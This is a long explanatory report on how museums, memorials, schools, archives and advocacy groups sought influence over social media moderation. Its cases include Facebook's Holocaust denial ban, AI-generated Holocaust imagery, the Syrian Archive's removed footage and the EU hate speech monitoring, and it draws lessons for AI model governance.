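# What museums, schools, archives and advocacy groups learned from social media, and what it predicts for AI

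## The institutions, the companies and what being late means

Social media companies write the rules on what users may post and build the software that ranks what people see. Researchers call such rules and decisions platform governance, whether companies or states make them. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter opened between 2004 and 2006. Museums, schools, archives and advocacy groups have all tried to influence platform governance since then, mostly after the platforms had grown large. Many of these organisations now want a say in how AI models behave, especially frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

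Museums, schools, archives and advocacy groups are civil society institutions, neither governments nor businesses, although some, such as state schools and national museums, are publicly funded. They have a recognised place in platform governance but little power. *Platform governance and civil society organisations* (Siapera and Farries, 2025) draws on earlier research in which states and firms make the decisions and civil society often does little more than lend them legitimacy.

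### What each institution had at stake

Museums and memorials want the public to find their collections and to trust what they find. Online, both depend on rankings the institutions don't control. In *The Four Illusions of AI* (2026), the American Alliance of Museums lists search rankings, recommendation engines, moderation systems and AI summaries among the things that determine whether people find a collection. An item can drop out of sight without anyone deleting it. Memorials to mass murder have a further problem, because denial of the crime circulates on the same platforms as their material.

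Social media affected educators even if they never posted. In 2023 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a US union with 1.8 million members, joined the American Psychological Association and three campaign groups in a report on how social media harms schools. AFT's press release, *New Report Calls Out Social Media Platforms for Undermining Schools*, lists disrupted lessons, bullying, dangerous viral challenges and the resources that schools divert to students with depression or suicidal thoughts. The report, *Likes vs. Learning*, draws on the experience of teachers, parents and clinicians and on lawsuits that school districts had filed, so it is good evidence of what schools were complaining about but weaker evidence of cause. The release calls social media a "root cause" of a youth mental health crisis, but the research consensus it goes on to describe concerns correlations.

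Archives collected material from social media platforms, so they could lose it when a platform deleted it. The Syrian Archive, which human rights activists founded in 2014, gathers footage of abuses in war zones, much of it from YouTube. *Documentation of War Crimes Disappeared by Automated Tools*, by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), reports that the International Criminal Court used videos the archive had found to support an arrest warrant over war crimes in Libya. In 2017 YouTube introduced new policies against graphic and pro-terrorist material, and hundreds of thousands of videos of the Syrian war disappeared. In The New Arab's *Assad's crimes may be forgotten*, Hadi al-Khatib, a co-founder of the archive, compared the situation to writing one's memories in a third party's book and said, "We don't have control of it."

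Advocacy groups disagree about which of the companies' mistakes matter most. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that fights antisemitism, wants companies to find and counter more hateful material. EFF, a digital rights group, worries at least as much about what companies take down by mistake. In a joint publication of EFF, the Syrian Archive and the human rights group WITNESS, Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues gave Chechen independence campaigners, Kurdish activists and satirists as examples of people hurt by blunt rules on extremism. Other groups care little about individual posts. Siapera and Farries interviewed senior staff at five European digital rights organisations in spring 2024. One refused to spend time on content moderation while the companies' systems went on amplifying harmful material. Another, whose team wanted to dismantle the platforms' business model,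 conceded that human rights workers depend on the platforms and that the team helps them get through to the companies. With only five interviewees, recruited through the researchers' own networks, the study cannot show how common each view is. It does show that a change one group wants may be one that another opposes, so "influence" has to mean movement towards what a particular group wanted.

### How a platform moderates a post

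Content moderation is how a platform finds, judges, labels, restricts or removes what users post. It begins when software or a person picks out a post, and on Facebook and Instagram it is usually software. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one AI model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system that then deletes the post, demotes it so that fewer people see it, or sends it to a human reviewer. If the software misses a post, a user can send a notice, which is a report that the post is illegal or breaks the platform's rules. A reviewer compares the post with the rules, and it stays up, comes down or loses reach. Meta sums up its options as "remove, reduce and inform", and it also counts strikes against accounts and restricts some of them.

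Software screens posts first because people post billions of items a day on the two platforms. In October 2023 Meta said that, for most types of violation, its technology found more than 90 per cent of offending content before anyone reported it. Meta's *Detecting violations* reports over 15,000 human reviewers, working in more than 80 languages. Notices from outsiders therefore lead to less than a tenth of the company's enforcement in those categories, which limits what even an excellent reporting channel can do directly. But the percentage leaves out offending posts that nobody at Meta found, and it counts easy and hard cases equally. Software copes badly with items that depend on context, and these are the items on which a museum or an archive is most useful. Meta gives the example of a set of near-identical screenshots in which two small word changes turn a false headline into an accurate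 one.

Human review is now shrinking. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) covers Meta's decision in March to rely less on contractors and more on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts enforcement precision, the share of its enforcement actions that were correct, at about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram for the first half of the year. By Meta's own estimate, roughly one action in eleven on Facebook was a mistake.

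### How an AI model gets its behaviour

The model behind a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so there is no stock of posts to moderate. The developer shapes the answers beforehand, in stages.

The developer first trains the model on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. Much of that text comes from the web, and the American Alliance of Museums objects in *Museums and AI* that developers mostly took it without permission or payment. At this stage, the model can continue almost any passage, whether a museum label or a racist pamphlet, in the original's style.

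After its main training, a model goes through post-training, which refines it for particular tasks. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international expert assessment, developers increasingly get their improvements at this stage. They commonly have people or other AI models compare several answers to the same prompt, then adjust the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. To define which answers are preferred, developers write a behaviour document that describes how the model should act, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Such a document may cover when the model should refuse, how it should treat a contested political question or what it should do with a false premise. It resembles a platform's rulebook, but a reviewer can look up the rulebook while judging a post, whereas developers have to train the model to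 follow its document, and the training does not always work.

The last safeguards are filters, which are separate programs that check prompts or answers while people use the model and block some of them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how developers layer safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring after release, so that one may work where another fails.

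When an outside institution sends a social media platform a successful notice, the platform takes down one post. An AI developer can't take down an answer that its model has not yet written, so to fix the problem it has to change the training text, the preferred answers, the behaviour document or the filters. Any such change can reach every user of the model at once.

### Six strategies

Partnership means working with a company under an agreement to exchange money, expertise or access. In July 2025 the AFT, its New York affiliate, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic set up an academy that aims to train 400,000 teachers in AI over five years. According to Fortune's *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (2025), the union gets millions of dollars for training and the companies get a way into schools. John Holleran, an instructor, says in AFT's *In the AI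 revolution, who gets to lead the nation's classrooms?* (2026) that the companies have no role in the course content. Teachers seem to have little influence on the companies either, though company representatives sometimes stop by to hear what they think.

Under priority reporting, platforms handle notices from chosen organisations before other notices. Schemes that a platform or another body sets up by choice, such as Meta's Trusted Partner programme, are called voluntary flagger schemes. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on platforms' duties over illegal content, transparency and risk, makes priority reporting a legal requirement. Under Article 22, national regulators certify trusted flaggers, whose notices platforms must handle first. Siapera and Farries complain that no published national criteria explain how an applicant's donors or past dealings with platforms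 affect its chances of certification.

Public pressure covers boycotts, open letters, critical reports and ratings. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that has long rated films and apps for parents, began rating AI products in 2023 (Dixon, 2026, *What we've learned from three years of testing AI*). It also lobbies for laws that bind the companies. On two consecutive days in May 2026, it welcomed California Assembly votes for a bill to keep children under 16 off platforms with addictive feeds and a bill on the safety of companion chatbots. Its *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 1709* (2026) and *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023* (2026) use nearly the same wording, and in both the group targets "the design".

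US school districts have sued social media companies, and publishers are suing AI companies over the use of copyrighted work in training.

An institution can also act without anyone's consent by deciding what to put online from its own collections, in what form and on whose servers, and who may copy it. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum did some of this in about 2000, when search engines were returning denial sites to people who asked whether the Holocaust had really happened. In *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* (Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues, 2026), a museum official and a co-author recall that the museum expanded its online resources and worked in partnership with Google to raise its site in the results. This control has a drawback when the owner of the material is not the one who preserves it. EFF objects that The New York Times and other publishers, wary of AI companies,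 now block the crawlers of the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of old web pages, and so leave gaps in the record of what they published. The Internet Archive also has a new kind of collection, for a project that DWeb Camp's *Ask Me Twice* (2026) introduces. It puts questions to many chatbots on a schedule and saves the answers.

### Three meanings of "late"

ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) announced the organisation's tests of six AI models, published that January. When the tests came out, Daniel Kelley, who runs the ADL's technology centre, said in JNS's *'Early enough' to stop artificial intelligence from having social media's Jew-hatred problem* that technology companies had begun to invest in the problem of antisemitism on social media "after the horse had left the barn". He thought it was still "early enough" with AI.

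Kelley was describing the companies as late. People who work in this field say much the same about regulators and watchdogs, though they don't always mean the same thing by "late."

Being late to social media sometimes meant that the product already had its design. The AFT and its partners wrote their principles in 2023 for companies to redesign products that students had used for years. Sometimes it meant that the public had already adopted the product. Evins (2025), a former policy official at Twitter and Meta, writes in *I had a front-row seat to the social media revolution* that by the time anyone tried to regulate the platforms they were "too big, too embedded, too essential". The institutions could not leave either. Syrian activists who rushed to build other archives in 2017 recognised that nothing could replace YouTube's reach. Being late could also mean that the company already had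 its business model. A platform that sells its users' attention to advertisers loses money on any change that makes people spend less time there, whether the demand comes in its second year or its twentieth.

Each kind of lateness has a different remedy. An institution that missed the design stage should try to get in before the next release. One that arrived after mass adoption needs a way to pressure the company that does not depend on users leaving, such as a law. Once the business model is settled, better timing alone will not help, and the group has to make the old conduct more expensive for the company than the new.

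The dates below set some organised responses beside the launch of the product concerned.

| Product and launch | Organised response | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2004 | DSA, with its trusted flaggers, comes into force, November 2022 | 18 years | Siapera and Farries |
| Facebook, 2004 | Teachers' union and partners demand redesign, 2023 | 19 years | AFT |
| YouTube, 2005 | Activists build other archives after mass removals, 2017 | 12 years | The New Arab |
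| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Teachers' union starts internal work on AI guardrails, from the release | None | AFT |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Common Sense Media begins rating AI products, 2023 | About 1 year | Dixon |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | ADL begins its tests of six models, August 2025 | Under 3 years | JNS |

The gaps are much shorter for AI, though the table makes the institutions look a little quicker than they were. Individual complaints to the social media companies began well before any of these responses. The AFT's claim to have started at once comes from its own email to members and concerns internal work; its academy with the developers opened more than two and a half years later. OpenAI had also been training language models for years before ChatGPT. The YouTube row, by contrast, makes the activists look slower than they were. They responded twelve years after the launch, but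 within months of the policies that did the damage. Because platforms keep changing, an institution can respond many years after a product's launch and still be prompt in responding to the decision that hurts it.

People disagree about how late it is for AI. Bruce Reed, who heads the AI work at Common Sense Media, told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, that "we're in the process of making the same mistake" but that it was not too late. Hendrix had just pointed out that hundreds of millions of people use these tools and that some school districts give them to pupils. Kelley and Reed both lead programmes that make little sense unless there is still time. Reed's institute also takes money from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, though Reed says funders have no say in its tests. Their optimism is not a finding from the record and needs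 to be checked against it.

The museum official and co-author who recalled the search engine episode saw the past differently. In their view, Holocaust scholars and educators never managed to slow any new medium, but they did reduce some of its worst effects by producing better material and getting help from the internet companies. They ask whether similar methods could work on language models. For all six strategies, the questions are which ones made social media companies act differently than they would have anyway, and whether those strategies would also change how a model behaves.

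## Case histories of museums, memorials and archives

A case history follows one decision from the first complaint to the outcome, using what the people involved wrote and said. It can establish the order of events and record the reasons managers gave. Sometimes it also shows how a survivor's or an archivist's demand reached the person who wrote the rule. It can't show what the company would have done if nobody had asked. The reasons people give afterwards are also somewhat suspect, because executives would rather credit evidence than pressure, and campaigners have members and donors who want to hear that the campaign worked.

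### Facebook's reversal on Holocaust denial

In a July 2018 interview with the technology site Recode, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, gave Holocaust denial as an example of content the company would tolerate (Segarra, 2018, *They're Not 'Intentionally Getting It Wrong.'*). Zuckerberg, who is Jewish, thought that deniers were not "intentionally" getting it wrong and that Facebook should protect even offensive posts unless they called for harm or violence. After an outcry, according to PBS, he called denial deeply offensive but still held that the best answer to bad speech was good speech.

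A little over two years later, on 12 October 2020, Facebook banned any content that denies or distorts the Holocaust. The US presidential election was three weeks away. That summer, the ADL, the civil rights group NAACP and others had organised an advertising boycott over hate speech, in which 1,000 companies paused their advertising for at least a month, according to Alberta Jewish News' *Facebook will now ban Holocaust denial, in a major shift*. The Claims Conference, which coordinates restitution payments for survivors, had posted a video on Facebook every day in which a survivor asked Zuckerberg to remove denial as hate speech. It posted the 75th the day before the ban. Other Jewish organisations had been talking to the company in private.

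Monika Bickert, then Facebook's head of content policy, gave the official reasons in *Removing Holocaust Denial Content* (Bickert, 2020). These were a documented rise in antisemitism and widespread ignorance of the Holocaust among the young. As evidence of the ignorance, Bickert relied on a survey in which almost a quarter of US adults aged 18 to 39 said that the Holocaust was a myth, that people had exaggerated it, or that they weren't sure. The Claims Conference (2020), one of the campaigners, had carried out the survey and welcomed the fact that Facebook "took note". Facebook's use of the campaigners' survey is the clearest trace of outside influence in the episode. The Claims Conference described the same 23 per cent as people who believe that the Holocaust did not happen, but Facebook used the milder and more accurate wording when it acted on the survey.

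Facebook also consulted outside experts privately. Bickert wrote that its earlier ban on stereotypes about Jews secretly running the world followed a year of such talks, so the company was reworking its rules on antisemitism by the autumn of 2019 at the latest, well before the boycott or the first survivor's video. Bickert thanked the World Jewish Congress, the American Jewish Committee, Britain's Community Security Trust and the Simon Wiesenthal Center by name, but not the ADL, which had helped lead the boycott. In Jewish Insider's *Facebook content policy chief explains Holocaust denial ban* (2020), the ADL's chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, said that Facebook had not consulted it on the subject. The groups that worked privately may have persuaded Facebook, or the company may have preferred not to be seen rewarding the group that had cost it advertising. The public record fits either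 explanation.

The evidence that the videos influenced the company's decision is weaker. Greg Schneider, the Claims Conference's executive vice president, believed that the survivors' moral authority had made a difference, but Zuckerberg never met the group, and Bickert's announcement did not mention its campaign. The timing proves little because the campaign posted every day, so whenever the company acted, there would have been a post the day before.

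In 2018 Zuckerberg treated Holocaust denial as a factual error, and Facebook removed hate speech but not posts that were merely wrong. In 2020 Facebook banned denial, announcing the ban as an update to its hate speech policy. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial and research centre, had long argued that denial is a form of antisemitism and therefore hate speech, as it recalled on the day of the ban (Yad Vashem, 2020). Most likely, the institutions supplied the argument and some of the evidence, and the events of 2020 made the company willing to use them.

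Greenblatt said that Jewish organisations had been requesting the change for more than a decade, so the first requests reached Facebook within about six years of its launch. Facebook, not the institutions, was responsible for the delay after that.

Yad Vashem also supported a gentler measure that came with the ban, Facebook's promise to direct people who searched for the Holocaust, or for its denial, to credible information elsewhere. In January 2021 Facebook began linking them to About Holocaust, an educational website run by the World Jewish Congress and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. TikTok later did the same. Such links are easy for platforms to adopt because moderators don't have to judge any posts and nobody can complain of censorship. But they don't reach people who see a denier's video only because the ranking software recommended it.

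### What the 2022 comparison of platforms can show

In 2022 the UN and UNESCO published *History under attack*, a study of Holocaust denial and distortion on five platforms, in partnership with the World Jewish Congress. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute gathered almost 4,000 posts about the Holocaust in English, French, German and Spanish in June and July 2021, and experts classified them by hand. The percentages in the University of Oxford's summary, *UN report* (2022), differ from those in the United Nations' summary.

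| Platform | Share denying or distorting, University of Oxford | Share denying or distorting, United Nations |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram | Nearly half | Nearly half |
| Twitter | 19% | 15% |
| TikTok | 17% | Not given |
| Facebook | 8% | Nearly 10% |
| Instagram | 3% | Not given |

UNESCO's press text, which beSpacific reproduced, uses Oxford's figures and puts Telegram at 49 per cent. Paul Salmons, who helped to draft the study, uses the lower figure for Twitter on the website of Paul Salmons Associates. Both sets rank the platforms in the same order, so the discrepancy matters little for the broad finding that Telegram, which hardly moderated, was far worse than the rest. But a gap of a few points is too small to rely on. On Telegram, the share passed 80 per cent for messages in German.

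Facebook and Instagram, where the 2020 ban applied, had the lowest shares. Ronald Lauder, president of the World Jewish Congress, concluded that concerted effort by platforms "leads to results". He may be right, but the study can't establish it, because the researchers collected the posts eight months after the ban and had no matching sample from before it. The share on Facebook could have been 8 per cent all along.

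Comparing platforms doesn't fill the gap either. Twitter announced its own ban on Holocaust denial within days of Facebook's, yet its share was about 1.5 times Facebook's on one count and more than double on the other. Something besides the written rule must have affected the shares, such as how hard each company enforced it, who used each platform or how its users communicated. In 2020 the ADL also found that most of the denial groups it came across on Facebook were private, and researchers who collect public posts can't count what circulates there.

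The percentages also depend on how much accurate material a platform carries. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 posts about the Holocaust deny or distort it, a share of 10 per cent. If museums and memorials publish another 1,000 accurate posts, the share falls to 5 per cent even if moderators delete nothing. Memorials that post heavily on Instagram may have lowered its percentage themselves. That would be a different achievement from getting Facebook to change its rules.

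The researchers found that deniers had learned to get past platforms' moderators with jokes and parody memes. Before the ban, Yad Vashem's chairman, Avner Shalev, had warned Zuckerberg of a similar problem, writing that keywords and algorithms could not identify antisemitism without human understanding.

### Enforcement after the ban

Later in October 2020 Greenblatt complained that it was still easy to find Facebook pages devoted to denial. Bickert had said that the company needed time to train its reviewers and software, so his complaint fairly described the first weeks, but it was too early to judge enforcement.

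The later evidence is worse. In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, loosened its moderation, saying it was censoring too much harmless content. It kept its written ban on Holocaust denial but relied far more on users to report offending posts. *Instagram accused of ‘pushing pure Nazism’ as Holocaust denial spreads* (Cregor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Luc Bernard, a video game designer who founded a Holocaust education charity, accused Instagram of radicalising young people with pro-Hitler videos that had drawn millions of views.

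A month later the Nexus Project, a research group on antisemitism, published its own test of Instagram. *Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes how the group opened several new accounts and searched for content related to Jews. On one account, the first result for "synagogue" was an AI-generated rabbi welcoming the Antichrist, with over a million views. After the testers watched antisemitic videos for less than an hour, nearly every post on the account's home page was antisemitic, and more than half came from verified accounts.

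The test shows how Instagram ranks content for someone who shows an interest in such material, which is alarming enough, but not what an ordinary user sees. The group calls the January 2025 rollback the turning point, but accounts opened in 2026 can't test that claim because nobody ran the same procedure in 2024. Antisemitism is also a broader category than Holocaust denial. Still, the campaigners won a written rule in 2020, and within five years the company had weakened it by cutting back enforcement, without having to repeal it.

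### The letter of January 2026

The same institutions then faced a kind of falsehood that the 2020 rule did not obviously cover. In the spring of 2025, social media pages began posting AI-generated pictures of concentration camps, with children crying behind barbed wire or prisoners embracing their liberators. Much of this mass-produced material, known as "AI slop", invents scenes from the Holocaust, often sentimental ones, rather than denying it.

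On 13 January 2026 a large group of German memorials, archives and museums published an open letter to social media platforms, available in English as Stiftung Hamburger Gedenkstätten und Lernorte's *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026). Its first signatories included the memorials at Bergen-Belsen, Buchenwald, Dachau and Neuengamme, the Jewish Museum Berlin, and the Arolsen Archives, which hold records on the victims of Nazi persecution. Institutions in Austria and Belgium joined later. The signatories distinguished between content farms, which use the Holocaust to attract clicks and advertising money, and people who try to dilute the facts or swap the roles of victim and perpetrator. In their view, AI-generated images from both groups also make users doubt authentic documents.

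They asked the platforms to do five things:

- look for AI content that distorts history without waiting for users to report it;
- let users report such content as misinformation;
- shut the accounts that spread it out of all monetisation programmes, which pay account holders for popular posts;
- label every piece of AI-generated content, and remove it if the account has broken the labelling rule;
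- work with memorials, archives and experts on better detection.

The signatories addressed all five to the companies that distribute the pictures and asked nothing of the companies that make the image generators, which can refuse a request before a picture exists. The distributors can only deal with the copies.

The German government quickly backed them. Wolfram Weimer, the minister of state for culture, supported labelling the pictures and removing them where necessary, Rinke and Mackenzie reported for Reuters. He also wanted to stop people making money from them and reminded the platforms of their duties under the EU's Digital Services Act, according to CBS News' *As world marks International Holocaust Remembrance Day* (2026). But by the end of January, the historian Iris Groschek, who works at the Hamburg memorials, had heard from none of the American platforms, including Meta. TikTok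 had replied that it wanted to exclude the accounts from monetisation and introduce "automated verification".

In Leibniz-HBI's *AI-Generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), the media researcher Jan-Hinrik Schmidt linked the silence to American politics. Platforms had little interest in regulating content of any kind, he argued, while Donald Trump and others were ready to call any intervention an attack on free expression. The letter's reach may also have been too small to worry anyone. Lantos Swett and Carmon (2026) wrote in *Yom HaShoah 2026* that April that it had gone "virtually unnoticed outside of Germany". That is an overstatement, since Reuters and the French agency AFP had both covered it, but the signatories had much less pressure behind them in the company's home market than the campaigners of 2020 did.

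The Neuengamme memorial then checked whether Meta was labelling AI-generated posts. Possin's *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte* ("AI slop writes history") examined 100 AI-generated Facebook posts from June to August 2026. Possin first searched for the name Neuengamme, then added posts from general searches for concentration camps and posts that Facebook recommended. Meta had labelled 34 of the 100 as AI-generated, made up of 26 of the 50 images but only 8 of the 50 videos. Another 56 had no label from either Meta or the account that posted them. Users had pointed out the use of AI in the comments on one post in five.

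Possin acknowledges that the sample is small and not random. It also includes only posts that were still online, so it can't show how many Meta had already taken down. But the letter's fourth demand was for labels "without exception", and seven months later Meta fell far short of that in this sample.

Possin found that most of these posts romanticise the Holocaust, with stories of solidarity among prisoners and of grateful survivors. The letter's signatories had worried about content that trivialises it. No single post spread widely. The median was 115 likes and the highest 2,307, so the problem was the number of posts, which came from 60 accounts. All but one seemed to be aimed at English speakers, so a German minister and German memorials were trying to clean up material meant mostly for people elsewhere.

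Progress on money was no better. In August 2026 Landymore reported, in *Meta Caught Paying Nazis to Post on Facebook*, that an investigation had found Meta paying prominent neo-Nazi accounts through an invitation-only monetisation programme. At the end of that month Summers, in *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait*, traced fake portraits of camp survivors, some of them Australian, to spammers on Facebook. These articles concern different accounts and can't show a trend, but they are hard to reconcile with Meta having taken the third demand seriously.

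Google, which owns YouTube and develops AI models, offered more concrete support in October 2026. Tachles' *Gegen Holocaustfälschungen* reported that Google's charitable arm, Google.org, was giving €300,000 to the Global Authentic Memory Initiative, and that the German government was giving another €100,000. The initiative helps archives and memorials prove that their digitised documents are genuine. An institution computes a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, then adds a time stamp and its electronic signature. A newspaper or teacher can later recompute the fingerprint to check that the file is the one the institution signed. The memorials at Dachau and Flossenbürg have run pilots.

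This is a useful service, but it marks the originals, whereas the memorials had asked platforms to mark the fakes. An unsigned picture could be a forgery or a real photograph from a family album that no archive has processed. The memorials also have to do the signing. Google had helped memorials before, for instance with online tours of the Auschwitz site (Auschwitz-Birkenau Foundation, *Google supports online tours of the Auschwitz memorial site*). In both projects, the company paid for better material from the institutions and did not change its own products.

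### When removal destroys evidence

Memorials wanted platforms to remove more content, but archives of war crimes had already seen how removals can go wrong. In its mass removals of 2017, YouTube used software to assess Syrian footage. A militia's propaganda and a witness's recording of the same militia may show the same flag, weapons and bodies. They differ in who filmed them and why, which the software could not determine.

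The Syrian Archive responded by no longer relying on the platform for storage. Its staff copy videos to their own servers, compute a fingerprint for each file and record the time, so that a court can later check for tampering. The German memorials have now adopted a similar technique. The archive also asked YouTube to put videos back, and YouTube restored some, conceding that it sometimes made mistakes with so much material. Mnemonic, the organisation that grew out of the Syrian Archive, has since set up similar collections for Yemen, Sudan and Ukraine. However, archivists can ask for a video's return only if they knew it existed, and they can be sure of keeping it only if they copied it in time.

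In *Video Unavailable* (2020), Human Rights Watch tried to measure the loss by checking the links to social media posts it had cited as evidence in its own reports, mostly from the previous five years. Of 5,396 items, 619 (11 per cent) were gone. This count does not measure wrongful removals by platforms, because users, such as frightened witnesses, may have deleted some of the posts themselves. It also understates the total loss, because it covers only material that a researcher had already seen and cited, and software increasingly deletes posts before anyone sees them.

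Human Rights Watch published that count in September 2020. Five weeks later Facebook banned Holocaust denial, and memorial organisations thanked it and urged it to remove more. The two requests are compatible in principle, because one concerns false claims about the past and the other concerns footage of the present, but the same software and the same hurried reviewers carry out both. When the German memorials ask platforms to act before any user complains, they are asking for more of the automated screening that removed the Syrian Archive's videos.

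Platforms' restrictions on graphic images could also hurt the memorials, because genuine photographs of the liberated camps show corpses. Possin found dead or badly injured prisoners in only 11 per cent of the AI-generated posts and suggested that the platforms' strict rules on violence might be one reason. If so, the rules already favour sanitised AI-generated images over genuine Allied photographs.

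Human Rights Watch proposed that platforms keep removing dangerous material from public view, but that an independent body preserve it for investigators. Memorials would lose nothing, but the companies would have to pay for storing material they had just decided to get rid of and for answering questions about it. No boycott or minister was pressing them to do so.

### What a collection is worth to an AI developer

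Libraries and archives hold a great deal of well-edited text that AI developers need for training, some of which exists nowhere else online. This seems to give these institutions bargaining power that they lacked with social media platforms such as Facebook and YouTube, which never needed anything that an archive owned.

Some institutions have given their text away. In June 2025 Harvard's law school library released almost a million public-domain books as AI training data, about 242 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Microsoft and OpenAI helped to pay for the work. The purpose was to give small research groups, as well as rich companies, access to a carefully documented collection. The collection can't have given Harvard much bargaining power with AI developers, because the books were out of copyright and Google, whose Google Books project produced the scans,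 had held copies for years.

Others found that developers were already copying their collections without asking, using crawlers, which are programs that visit web pages one after another and copy them. For *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (2025), Michael Weinberg of the GLAM-E Lab, a research group that works with cultural institutions, surveyed 43 institutions. Traffic had recently increased at 39, and 27 of those attributed the increase to bots collecting AI training data. Some noticed only when their websites stopped working. Institutions with a problem are the most likely to answer such a survey, so the proportions don't apply to museums in general. Crawlers strain a server because they request everything, including thousands of large image files that nobody has opened in months, while human visitors open a few popular pages that the server keeps ready.

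In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and a vast library of free images, reported that its bandwidth for image and video downloads had grown by half since January 2024. Bots accounted for 65 per cent of its most expensive traffic but only about 35 per cent of page views. The usual defence is a file on the website listing the pages crawlers should not visit. Compliance is voluntary, and Weinberg's respondents reported that many bots ignored the file. Stronger barriers cost money that public collections often don't have. The budget of the German Digital Library, the national portal for digitised culture, fell by a fifth to €3.6 million in 2026, according to Politik und Kultur.

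Wikipedia's articles are free for anyone to reuse, so Wikimedia can't charge for permission. Instead, it earns income by selling a fast, reliable, machine-readable feed of the whole collection. In January 2026 it named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Perplexity and Mistral among the customers. Companies pay for the feed because they want Wikipedia's corrections every day. A finished collection of nineteenth-century letters doesn't change, so a developer needs to copy it only once.

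American copyright law further limits archives' power over AI developers. In June 2025 US judge William Alsup ruled, in a suit brought by authors, that Anthropic could lawfully buy printed books, scan them and train its models on the scans, but that this did not excuse the pirated copies it had collected. Anthropic then agreed to pay the copyright holders $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each pirated book. A library that had looked after the same books for a century had no claim to the money, and developers could buy second-hand copies instead of using the library's. Owning an object gives an archive power over a developer only when the object is unique, or close to it, and the archive has not yet put it online.

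Refusing access is also an option, but it can harm the wrong party. In August 2025 the discussion site Reddit stopped the Internet Archive from saving most of its pages because AI companies had been taking Reddit's posts from the archive's copies. The archive had not trained any AI models, yet it lost the ability to preserve one of the largest records of everyday conversation on the web. It has since lost the ability to do the same for some news.

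The dilemma is sharper for memorials. They exist to spread knowledge of what happened, but if they shut crawlers out, models will learn about the Holocaust from whatever remains, and deniers have no reason to block crawlers. Letting crawlers in also has drawbacks. Makhortykh (2026) observes in *The Mnemonic Paradox* that memorials have never had so much good material online, yet struggle to get it to their audiences. In the essay's German version, in Politik und Kultur, Makhortykh adds that chatbot users don't need to follow a link to the memorial because the answer is already on the screen, and that even ordinary questions can produce distorted answers. A memorial that supplies its documents may improve those answers, but it has no control over the later training that determines how a model uses them.

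## Tests that report content and count what is removed

The memorials got a written rule when Facebook banned Holocaust denial in 2020, and the complaints since then have been about enforcement. In a monitoring exercise, outside organisations check enforcement by reporting content to platforms over a fixed period and recording the responses. The main result is the removal rate, the share of reported items that a platform takes down. The longest series of these tests comes from the European Union, and civil society institutions collected most of the data.

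### How the EU's exercise worked

In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed a voluntary code of conduct on illegal hate speech that they had negotiated with the European Commission, the EU's executive. Digital rights groups protested at being excluded from the talks. The companies promised to review most notices of hate speech within 24 hours and to remove content that proved illegal. Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and others joined later.

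The Commission then tested whether the companies were keeping their promise. *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (Michalon, 2025) describes the test, which drew on one that the German organisation jugendschutz.net had run for the German government earlier in 2016. Each round took about six weeks. Anti-racism groups, LGBT organisations, Roma associations and a few public bodies did the reporting, with 12 organisations in the first round and 36 in the seventh. Each organisation looked for posts it believed were illegal under its country's law against inciting hatred.

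A reporter first sent a notice about a post as an ordinary user, without naming their organisation. If the platform ignored it, an organisation in the platform's voluntary flagger scheme could report the post again through the priority channel. The reporter recorded whether the post came down, how quickly the platform assessed it, whether the platform replied and which group the post attacked. The Commission combined the records and published the results.

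The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) reports that in the seventh round, from 28 March to 13 May 2022, the organisations sent 3,634 notices, 2,765 through ordinary channels and 869 through priority channels. Facebook and Twitter received nearly three quarters of them.

### Results from 2016 to 2022

The table gives the first round and the last three rounds under the original code. The 2016 figures come from a Commission guide that EUbusiness reprinted, and the later figures come from the 2022 factsheet and its predecessor, the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2021).

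| Results published | Reporting period | Removal rate | Reviewed within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Late 2016 | 28% | 40% |
| 2020 | Late 2019 | 71% | 90.4% |
| 2021 | March to April 2021 | 62.5% | 81% |
| 2022 | March to May 2022 | 63.6% | 64.4% |

The reporting behind the 2020 peak took place in late 2019, before the pandemic. Review speed fell much further than removals did. In 2022 the companies were still reviewing most notices within a day, as promised, but they had lost more than half of the improvement in speed since 2016.

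Removal rates varied widely between platforms. In 2022 YouTube removed 90.4 per cent of what the organisations reported, Facebook 69.1, TikTok 60.2, Instagram 58.4 and Twitter 45.4. Only YouTube had improved since 2021, when it removed 58.8 per cent. If it had stayed at that level, the overall rate would have been about 60 per cent, so the slight recovery in the table is due to YouTube alone.

### The revised code and the 2025 exercise

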